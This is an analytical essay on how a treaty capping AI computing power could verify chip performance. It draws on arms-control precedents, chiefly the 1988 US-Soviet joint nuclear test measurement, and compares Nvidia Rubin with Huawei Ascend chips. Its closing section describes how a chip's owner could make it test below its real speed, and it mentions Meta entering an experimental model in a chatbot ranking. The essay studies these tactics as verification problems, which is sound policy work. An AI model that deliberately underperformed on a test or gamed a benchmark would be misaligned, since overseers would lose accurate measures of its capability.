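The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) shows that the duty to demonstrate new weapons is light. A state can fulfil it at an air show or a trade show, and need not hold a demonstration if another state has already shown the same weapon. Each state also has the "sovereign right" to decide whether a weapon is a new type or a new version. It must supply data on new versions but demonstrate only new types, so a government that would rather not show a weapon can describe it as a version of an old one. START gave governments less room to do this because it counted a missile as a new type if it differed from older ones by set percentages.

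Belarus held a weapons demonstration on 4–6 July 2018, which the state news agency BelTA described in *OSCE briefed on Belarusian army's latest weapons* (2018). It began with a briefing for 38 representatives of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre and 19 countries, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They were due to visit a mechanised brigade the next day to see the Polonez, a multiple rocket launcher, and the Nona M1, a 120-millimetre mortar. Major-General Oleg Voinov, who was in charge, hoped the event would "melt the ice of mistrust".

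Only about a third of the OSCE's members attended Belarus's demonstration of the Polonez. The Belarusian army had received the weapon in 2016, so the demonstration was at least six months late unless Belarus counted deployment from a later date. No outside body enforces the deadline.

### Cost, access and proof

Photographs took the least work of the three methods. The CFE parties exchanged photographs of all their existing types at once, in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. A demonstration takes the host a few days' work, and the visitors have to travel to it. A START exhibition took the most work, since the host had to unpack a missile and escort foreign inspectors while they measured it.

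The methods also differ in how much control the owner gives up. A photograph of a tank's exterior reveals little that a foreign officer could not see at a parade. Visitors to a demonstration get closer, but they see only what the host chooses to show and, unlike START inspectors, have no right to measure anything.

Only the START exhibition tested a declared figure. CFE photographs helped inspectors recognise a vehicle, and visits to bases could later expose a false declaration, but the figures themselves were still only the owner's claims. A demonstration shows foreign officers that the weapon exists and lets them ask questions. It would be of little use in a dispute over numbers, because nobody has to measure the weapon or sign a joint report.

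The CFE parties could accept unconfirmed figures because a false figure would seldom have changed the count. A T-72 weighs about 40 tonnes, so a state that misstated its weight by 10 percent would still have had to count it as one tank. A similar error in an AI chip's rating would apply to every chip of that model. If a treaty allowed a state computing power equal to 100,000 reference chips, and the state's own chip performed the same as the reference chip but was rated 10 percent too low, the state could hold about 111,000 of them.

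Data sheets and photographs cost less than joint tests and would probably be enough for chips far too slow to matter for the limit, and for versions whose owner accepts the type's full rating. Governments would then need joint tests only for a new type, or for a version that its owner wanted to count for less toward the limit.

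## The joint measurement of nuclear tests in 1988

In the summer of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the power of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. It is the closest precedent in arms control for a joint test of an AI chip. The visiting scientists had to find out what a device could do while its owner was determined to keep the design secret, whereas START inspectors confirmed a missile's dimensions.

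### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons from the end of March 1976. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the choice of that number had little to do with measuring yields. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the offer overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150.

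The treaty relied mainly on distant seismic stations. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and analysts average the strength of the shaking at many stations into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The United States had fitted A and B to its own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the shaking, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs little. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. The Americans had seen the same effect on their own territory, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island in 1965.

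In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring service accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it adopted only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This made some tests near the 150-kiloton limit look like violations, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that with the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet readings were consistent with yields within the limit. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had run its own seismic experiments with Soviet scientists.

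Even with the right correction, readings varied at random. American officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, but the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion being measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. A state that cheated was also as likely to get a reading that was too high as one that was too low.

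Seismologists could also shrink the error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. If K is 2, two methods give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

### Measuring next to the bomb

Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, shortening it within a few thousandths of a second, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A more powerful explosion drives the shock wave outward faster. The two states called this the hydrodynamic method in the protocol they later signed.

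In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that Americans had experience with. Officials often left out the condition about rock. The method was also sensitive to the test setup. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb shifts the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

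The yield estimate also depended on which part of the recording analysts used. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one stretch gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower stretch gave an average of 60, but analysts knew to use it only because they had experience with similar tests. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

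The Soviet government preferred seismic measurement, which kept foreigners away from its test sites. After arguing from their own data, the two sides agreed to try both methods together on real explosions.

### Nevada in August, Kazakhstan in September

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987. A Soviet delegation toured the Nevada Test Site the following month. Technicians were already at work when the foreign ministers signed the formal agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in August, eight months after the summit, and the second in September.

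Forty-five Soviet specialists were working in Nevada by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. They lived in a government settlement in the desert and commuted 35 miles to the test hole, where the bomb lay 2,020 feet (616 metres) down. The test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to try out the measuring methods.

The Americans had to bring more to Kazakhstan. They needed a cable hole that ran parallel to the bomb's hole all the way down, since a drift of one metre would spoil the result. Troy Wade, then a senior official at the US Department of Energy, recalled in an oral history, *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II* (2004), that the Soviets warned they could not drill a hole straight enough. The Americans told them to go ahead, and the hole came out crooked. The Americans then offered to drill one themselves. Wade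 expected the Soviets to refuse, but they agreed.

US Air Force transport planes flew the equipment out through Helsinki, where Soviet pilots and navigators came aboard. According to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, the drill rig, which left in April, weighed 110,000 pounds (50 tonnes), and the CORRTEX equipment, which followed in July, weighed 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes). Wade remembered about five planeloads for the drilling and a cost of around $12 million.

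The Americans exploded the Nevada device, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August. CORRTEX put its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the favoured American method had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismic stations had measured a lawful 140 kilotons, as planned. The State Department said the test had conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that neither side had a problem with it. The CORRTEX result was compatible with a yield within the limit, since its uncertainty factor of 1.3 allowed for a true yield anywhere from about 120 to 210 kilotons.

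The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, by the seismologists Sykes and Ekstrom, used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the yield at 113 kilotons, a figure very close to the on-site measurements. The uncertainty factor was 1.28 at the 68 percent level, so there were roughly two chances in three that the true yield lay between 88 and 145 kilotons.

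Each government could find support for its own view in these results. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Two explosions are too few to rank the methods, and the specialists still disagreed afterward, but the experiment gave both governments enough practice with each other's equipment to write rules for using it.

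### What each side feared

The negotiators' main worry was what they called "intrusiveness". A cable ten metres from a bomb can pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse as well as its shock wave, and Wade explained that instruments so close could "tell you more than just the yield" and begin to reveal the design. Both sides feared this. The Soviet government had agreed to reconsider its opposition to on-site measurement only if the Americans could show that the method would not expose how its bombs worked.

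The two sides also had ordinary worries about spying. The Los Angeles Times reported that in Nevada, Americans could not go inside the orange plastic fence around the Soviet trailers without an invitation. Another fence protected the cables running from the Soviet instruments, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. The 105-page agreement allowed each host to search the visitors' belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors opened crates packed by three Americans and found tools, wire, and soil and rock from the test site. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the three did not go back.

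To protect the designs, the negotiators drew on an idea from the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which neither side had yet put into practice. As Wade described it, the visitors would send two complete sets of measuring equipment, and the host would take the boxes apart and choose which set the visitors could use. Visitors who hid an extra sensor would run a high risk of being caught.

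### The protocol of 1990

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990, and it entered into force with the 1974 treaty on 11 December. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes both texts in full. The protocol let each side keep its preferred method. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other state could use the cable, its own seismometers at three stations inside the testing state's territory, or both. For planned yields above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the hole and take rock samples. The testing state had to give 200 days' notice and say whether the planned yield exceeded 35 or 50 kilotons, but did not have to give the yield itself.

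Many of the rules limited what the visitors could learn:

- The testing state could examine a sample of every piece of equipment in advance and reject components it considered intrusive.
- For each test, the visitors could bring their main instruments only as two identical sealed sets. The testing state chose one for use and could take the other apart for up to 30 days. For the cables in the hole, it shuffled the two sets together first.
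- The testing state supplied a device, of a model both sides had approved, that cut off any signal on the cable unrelated to the yield measurement. It alone controlled the device once everyone had left the area before the explosion.
- The visitors made two identical copies of the data, and the testing state picked the one it wanted to keep.
- After the test, the testing state could hold the used equipment for 30 days. If it erased the equipment's memory, this did not count as damage.

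The cut-off device resembled later information barriers, which release only an agreed answer about a secret object. A joint chip test would risk revealing secrets too, because an engineer who times a program on a new accelerator can also learn a good deal about how the chip works.

The negotiators also had to stop the testing state from distorting the result. If the bomb sits at one end of its container, energy flows to the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The protocol defined a standard arrangement, with a container no longer than 12 metres and a cable hole about 11 metres from the bomb's hole. A state could use a different arrangement for a test above 50 kilotons, but the other side could then demand a reference test, an ordinary explosion in similar ground nearby. The visitors measured the reference test's yield with their cable and compared the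 seismic signals of the two explosions.

Up to 35 visitors could work at the site for an ordinary test, and they paid most of their own costs. The testing state kept full control of the explosion and did not have to wait if the visitors' instruments broke down. Both team leaders signed a factual report, which could list unresolved doubts. A joint commission handled disputes and could change the measuring procedures without amending the treaty. START's negotiators, by contrast, left the method for weighing missiles to their commission without a joint trial to build on.

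American teams never used the new rights at a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocol took effect. The experiment also let Soviet and American nuclear physicists meet in person, a benefit the negotiators had not planned. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered this the experiment's main result, according to a recollection quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

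### From a bomb's yield to a chip's speed

An explosion has only one yield, so if a cable measurement gives 160 kilotons and a seismic one gives 140, at least one of them is wrong. Better calibration should bring the two closer, and the evidence suggests that it did. Van der Vink and Paine compared four yields published in a Soviet journal in 1989 with estimates from seismic signals recorded in Norway, and all four estimates were within 30 percent of the published yields.

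A chip has no single speed of this kind, because its speed depends on the task and the software. Suppose a Huawei accelerator runs at 60 percent of an Nvidia H100's speed when training one model and at 80 percent when answering users' questions with another. Both figures can be exactly right, and more measurement would not make them agree. The two governments would have to choose a task, or a way of averaging several tasks.

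A chip is easier to measure in other respects. Engineers can time a program to a fraction of a percent and run it again an hour later, whereas each American nuclear test cost $10 million to $60 million and destroyed the device. Precision matters because an uncertainty factor of 1.3 would be much too large for a rating that applies to every chip of a model.

Joint chip tests could easily repeat the problem with the Nevada formula. A test program that Nvidia's engineers had spent years tuning for their own chips would probably make a Huawei chip look slower than it is, just as a formula fitted to Nevada made Soviet bombs look bigger than they were. To correct for this in 1988, seven weeks before Kearsarge, each side gave the other the yields of five past tests and rock samples from its test sites. Two governments that wanted to compare accelerators could similarly start with older models that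 both can already buy and test.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed any further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods to delay a complete ban. They cite a former Pentagon official who said that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because talks about it used up time and it could not detect secret tests. A government that did not want a limit on AI computing could likewise delay one by asking for another round of measurements.

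## What a joint test of a new accelerator would measure

A missile's declared data fit on one form, and a START inspection team could check the dimensions with tape measures in a day. A chip's declaration sheet would be about as short, but looking at the chip would confirm only the less important entries. Engineers would have to run programs to check the speeds, and the results would depend heavily on who wrote the programs.

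In December 2026 the chips for such a session would be Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950DT. By the start of the month Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 chips at 72 to a rack, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). The first cluster built on the 950DT started work in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei plans to release the 950DT's successor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei's 2025 roadmap had put the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027.

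### The declaration sheet

A sheet modelled on the treaty forms would list the chip's peak speed at each precision, memory size, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and the arithmetic units), chip-to-chip bandwidth, power draw, die area (the area of the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) and part markings. The figures below come from Nvidia's specification page and *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by a senior Huawei executive.

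| Entry | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits (trillion operations a second) | 35,000 | 2,000 | 17.5 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 17,500 | 1,000 | 17.5 |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 288 | 144 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 19.2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions (terabytes a second) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Rubin's figures are 1.5 to 17.5 times the Huawei chip's, depending on the row of the table, so the choice of what to measure would matter more than any error in the measurements.

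With the chip switched off, inspectors could check part of the sheet by reading the part number, counting the memory stacks (Rubin has eight) and, if the host removed the metal lid, measuring the dies with a caliper. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI computing, estimates that the Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each. To check the power draw, inspectors would need a meter on the supply line while the chip was under heavy load. They could confirm speeds and bandwidths only by running a program on the chip.

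The sheet would also have to define what counts as one chip. An Ascend 910C, the 950's predecessor, has two compute dies in one package, and software treats each die as a separate device. A 384-card system therefore has 768 numbered workers in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend clusters. Nvidia also joins two dies in a package but sells them as a single GPU. If one government declared speed per die and the other per package, the comparison would be off by a factor of two.

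Published figures for the same hardware can differ by far more than START's tolerance of 3 percent. Xu gave the speed of Huawei's pod of 384 Ascend 910C chips as up to 300,000 trillion operations a second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the same pod at 230,400 trillion. Xu's figure works out to 781 trillion per chip, 30 percent more than the paper's 600 trillion. Nvidia has also changed its own figures. An earlier table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives Rubin 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, but Nvidia now lists 19.2. A government should therefore declare figures for the chip that its factories are delivering, and send a new sheet if a figure changes.

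Huawei sells two variants of the Ascend 950 with the same compute die. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT has 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Engineers could therefore test the arithmetic on one variant and the memory on both.

### Total processing performance

The US export-control measure turns the sheet's peak speeds into one number. The formula is in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the agency that runs the controls:

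TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry, including in its data sheets, counts each step as two operations. The exporter adds up the figures for all the processing units on the chip and uses the precision that gives the highest total.

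- Rubin at 4 bits: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000
- Rubin at 8 bits: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000
- Rubin at 16 bits: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000
- Ascend 950DT at 4 bits: 2,000 × 4 = 8,000
- Ascend 950DT at 8 bits: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

Rubin's TPP is therefore 140,000 and the 950DT's is 8,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin at 4 bits, which would give a TPP of 200,000. But that figure is "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, and the rule counts only dense arithmetic.

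By the same formula, Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If the parties to the MIRI draft treaty converted chips into H100-equivalents by TPP, two Rubin chips would exceed the treaty's threshold of 16, while a Chinese laboratory could keep 31 Ascend 950DTs below it. If they converted by memory bandwidth, the laboratory could keep only about 16, since the 950DT's bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, according to Epoch AI.

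Calculating TPP requires no test, because the rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A company has good reason to advertise a high speed, but a government under a cap would gain from declaring a low one.

Such a formula can also go out of date. In 2006 the United States replaced an earlier one, composite theoretical performance, because it had not kept up with new designs and gave cheap mass-market machines ratings similar to those of specialised supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). TPP treats all 4-bit numbers alike, though the formats already differ. Nvidia's 4-bit format groups numbers in blocks of 16 that share a scaling factor. Huawei's uses blocks of 64, which match the width of the arithmetic units in Ascend chips, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language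 Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026). The same model could be more accurate in one format than in the other.

### Small programs that approach the peak

The chip test most like START's tape measure is a short program that does one thing as fast as the hardware allows. For arithmetic, the program multiplies two large tables of numbers. If the first has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the job takes M × N × K multiply-accumulate steps:

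speed = 2 × M × N × K ÷ time

With M at 7,168, N at 4,096 and K at 8,192, the multiplication takes about 481 billion operations. A chip that did 1,000 trillion operations a second would finish in about half a millisecond, so engineers would repeat the multiplication many thousands of times and time the whole run.

Even a program this simple falls short of the peak. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's account of running DeepSeek-R1 on its 384-chip pod, includes tests of 8-bit multiplication on one Ascend 910 die. The die reached 77.4 to 82.7 percent of its peak, depending on the shape of the tables. It used only a small part of its memory bandwidth, so a shortage of data did not cause the gap.

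Engineers measure memory bandwidth by timing a program that copies an array of numbers, then dividing the bytes moved by the time taken. Huawei ran a similar test using attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. When memory was the bottleneck, Huawei's software used 84.1 percent of the Ascend's bandwidth. DeepSeek's software used 89.6 percent of the bandwidth of an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

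The main errors are easy to make but fairly easy to prevent. If the array is too small, it stays in the chip's fast internal memory and the result is too high. The chip may also lower its clock speed as it heats up, or the program may use a lower precision than the sheet states. Engineers can set the array sizes in advance, log the clock speed and temperature, and compare the answers with another machine's. They could also practise beforehand on Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service, which the company planned to open to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

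### Reference workloads

A reference workload is closer to what people buy the chips for. In training, the quantity to measure is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the chip processes each second. Engineers compare it with the peak through a ratio they call model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the operations per token for a transformer, the standard design for language models:

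operations per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Each parameter, one of the model's adjustable numbers, takes part in about three multiply-accumulate steps per token, one on the forward pass through the model and two on the backward pass. Each step counts as two operations, which makes six per parameter. The rest of the formula covers attention. A model with 10 billion parameters, for example, needs about 60 billion operations per token before attention. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second that trained this model at 4,000 tokens a second would do 240 trillion useful operations a second, or 24 percent of its peak.

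The *Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but two teams that published their training figures in 2026 reached about half that. One trained a language model on Nvidia's B300, the chip before Rubin (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)), and the other trained Turkish models on H100s (*Mecellem Models* (2026)).

| Work | Chip | Share of peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying tables, 8 bits | Ascend 910 | 77–83% | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
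| Attention, limited by arithmetic, 16 bits | Ascend 910 | 65% | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| Attention, limited by arithmetic, 16 bits | H800 | 67% | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| Training, 16-bit peak | B300 | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Training, 16-bit peak | H100 | 19–21% | *Mecellem Models* |

The gap looks even wider in TPP. Epoch AI gives the B300 a peak of 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which is a TPP of 54,000. The Beam team's result, 21 percent of the 16-bit peak, is about 470 trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 7,600. By this measure, the chip delivered 14 percent of its rating.

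Small choices about what to count can change the result a lot. The Beam team left attention out of the operation count, which made a difference of about 2 percent for its model. But *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports that attention was 26.5 percent of the operations for a small model trained on Ascend chips. The paper recalculates the counts instead of relying on the ones built into the training software. Beam's MFU also fell from 21 to 18 percent when the team averaged over all the steps, including the slow ones after each restart.

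Two tests can also use different models with the same name. For *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), independent testers ran two common image-recognition models on a chip from the company Hailo and got speeds that did not match Hailo's published ones. They concluded that Hailo had probably used a lighter version of each model.

An accelerator's speed at answering users' questions depends on how long the questions are and how quickly the answers must arrive. On Huawei's pod, each Ascend 910 produced 2,733 tokens a second when prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens long and each token could take up to 50 milliseconds. It produced 1,943 with prompts of 4,096 tokens, and only 538 when each token of the answer had to arrive within 15 milliseconds. A joint test would have to fix these conditions and a minimum accuracy, because storing a model's numbers in fewer bits makes it faster but sometimes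 less accurate. Huawei's engineers compared their 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks and found the two about equal.

### Runs on many chips

When many chips train one model together, they spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. The quantity to measure is scaling efficiency:

scaling efficiency = speed of n chips ÷ (n × speed of one chip)

If one chip trained 4,000 tokens a second and 64 of them together trained 200,000, the efficiency would be 78 percent (illustrative figures). According to the *Guide*, communication overhead is about 10–15 percent at 64 GPUs. If engineers split the model into four stages that work like an assembly line, idle time can take another 15–25 percent. Scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, so a joint test would have to specify which chips in the building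 take part.

The chip-to-chip figures on the declaration sheet don't show how fast data can move across a whole system. In a Rubin rack, any of the 72 chips can reach any other at full speed. Huawei's new pods connect up to 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI points out that the bandwidth Huawei quotes is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip travels over links that other chips also use. Huawei does not publish the speed between pairs of chips or between the two halves of a pod, so engineers would have to measure both.

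Huawei's paper includes one such test, of an operation that sends tokens to the parts of the model that will process them. Bandwidth per die fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes a second as the test grew from 8 to 256 dies. On Nvidia's H800 it fell from 46 to 39 per GPU. The comparison favours Huawei because its chips used the pod's fast internal network, while the H800s used an ordinary data-centre network.

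Pods are also too big to carry to a test site. A full 8,192-chip pod occupies 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. Xu projected that it would train models 17 times as fast as Huawei's 384-chip pod, with 21 times as many chips. If both figures refer to the same model, each chip in the larger pod would do about a fifth less work. A treaty that included network losses in a chip's rating would need a different rating for every cluster size. Rating the chip alone and treating large pods separately would be simpler.

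### How software changes the score

Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips cannot run each other's native programs, which are written for CUDA and CANN respectively. Developers can write in a more general language that works on both, but each company's software still translates the program into instructions for its chip, and the quality of that translation affects the score.

In November 2026, *Ascend-SpMM* presented new software for multiplying tables that consist mostly of zeros. On 820 test tables and an unchanged Ascend chip, it was on average 13 to 21 times as fast as the best existing Ascend program. Few people had tuned software for this niche kind of arithmetic, and work on the main parts of a language model brings smaller gains. On Huawei's pod, overlapping two batches of work made reading prompts 23 to 31 percent faster and writing answers 6 to 9 percent faster.

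Software can also decide whether a program runs at all. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. By July 2026, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend pod, using an AI agent to optimise the low-level programs. Such agents will probably make scores rise faster. In 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code and open the interfaces to the rest, which would make it easier for foreign engineers to write a test for Ascend chips.

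### AMD against Nvidia, December 2023

Two American companies, AMD and Nvidia, publicly disagreed over such a comparison in December 2023. On 6 December AMD launched the MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's H100, and said that a server with eight MI300Xs ran the language model Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as a server with eight H100s. A week later Nvidia replied that AMD had not used optimised software for the H100, and that the H100 was twice as fast when properly tested.

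Within days, AMD objected that Nvidia had run its own software on the H100 but the general-purpose program vLLM on the MI300X, and had compared 8-bit arithmetic on its own chip with 16-bit arithmetic on AMD's. AMD also objected that Nvidia had switched from measuring how long one answer takes to measuring how many answers a server can handle. AMD then published new results from an improved version of its own software. The MI300X's advantage was now 2.1 times when both chips ran vLLM, and 1.3 times when the H100 ran Nvidia's software.

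The two companies disagreed about which software and precision to use and which quantity to compare, though neither had changed its chip and both may have reported their measurements correctly. Two governments would have to settle all three questions before a test session began.

Huawei's paper has the same weakness. Its engineers tuned their own system and took the Nvidia figures from other people's publications. An Ascend 910 processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second, which is 90 percent of the speed others had reported for an H100, although the Ascend has only about 76 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. That is 40 percent faster than DeepSeek's H800s in normal service, but 28 percent slower than an H800 in DeepSeek's own performance test. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to do worse in practice than their peak suggests, because CANN is less mature. Huawei's result and Epoch AI's expectation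 could both be right, since a company's best engineers can get much better performance on one model than ordinary customers get across many models.

### Whose program counts

Two governments could run the same program on both chips, let each owner run its own best program, or calculate a physical upper limit without running any program.

A common program can be less fair than it sounds, because somebody has to adapt it to each chip, and the side with less practice on the other's hardware will usually do it badly. Both sides could read every line of it, though.

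The owner knows the chip best, so its own program should give the highest score. In MLPerf, the industry's main series of benchmarks, companies already tune their own software for fixed models and accuracy targets. They want to win, but a government whose chip counts against a cap would have a reason to score low.

A physical limit does not depend on anyone's programming:

peak speed = 2 × multiply-accumulate units × clock speed

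A hypothetical chip with 250,000 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per clock cycle, and a clock of 2 billion cycles a second could do 1,000 trillion operations a second, and no later software could raise that figure. However, the inspecting party would have to learn how many units the chip has, which its owner may regard as secret.

The number of transistors is easier to estimate, and US export rules already use it. Under the 2025 rule, a factory that makes advanced chips for others must presume that a chip falls under the controls unless it can show otherwise, for example by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory may estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the greatest density that its manufacturing process allows. This gives an upper limit, often higher than the true count, so a chip whose estimate is under the threshold is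 certainly small enough.

The method is too crude to give a precise rating. Based on Epoch AI's figures for die area and density, an Ascend 950 has room for about 90 billion transistors. If Rubin's two compute dies are as large as manufacturing allows, about 850 square millimetres each, they have room for about 380 billion. On that assumption, Rubin delivers about 370 units of TPP per billion transistors, compared with 90 for the Ascend. A rule that assumed Rubin's efficiency for every chip would rate the Ascend at about 33,000 TPP, four times its declared figure, and China would surely reject such a rule.

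The best choice is probably to rate chips by peak speed. Running a small program would establish a minimum for that speed, and the number of computing units and the clock speed would establish a maximum. For an Ascend 910 die, the program would confirm about 80 percent of the declared peak, and the remaining 20 percent would depend on the physical count of units. The parties could add memory bandwidth as a second figure to correct for chips with slow memory.

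### START's 3 percent applied to chips

An illustrative chip might have a declared peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second. START's tolerance would allow a measured speed from 970 to 1,030. The table-multiplying program runs at about 800, so even an honest declaration would fail.

The owner would do better to declare the speed of the agreed program as well. If it declared 800, the permitted range would be 776 to 824. A chip with readings of 797 and 803 would pass, because the readings agree within 1 percent, as START required, and their average of 800 is within that range.

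Suppose the declared sustained training speed on the same sheet is 4,000 tokens a second, with an allowed range of 3,880 to 4,120. Readings of 3,950 and 3,980 average 3,965, so the chip passes again. A year later, the company releases software that makes training 25 percent faster, and the chip reaches about 4,960. It would now fail, although the declaration was true and the hardware has not changed. A tolerance on sustained speed therefore makes sense only for a named version of the software, which the parties would have to store with the results.

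A 3 percent error also matters more for chips than it did for missiles, because it applies to every chip of the model. Under a cap equal to 100,000 reference chips, a rating 3 percent too low could allow about 3,100 extra chips. Rating the chip by its measured performance instead of the declared figure would remove most of that advantage. The parties could also tighten the tolerance to 1 percent for small programs if they tested several chips, since chips from the same production line run at slightly different speeds.

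## How a chip could be made to test below its real performance

Companies that tune a product for a benchmark normally want a high score. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick language model in a public chatbot ranking, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different model, as Ferrara recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), and the ranking's operators tightened their rules. Such rules would help little under a treaty that caps computing power, because a chip's owner would benefit from a low score. If the treaty's tests rated a chip at half its true speed, the owner could hold twice as many.

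Slowing a chip for a test is useful only if its owner can restore the speed afterward. The deception is easier with a chip that only one government's laboratories use, because customers run their own tests on chips sold on the open market.

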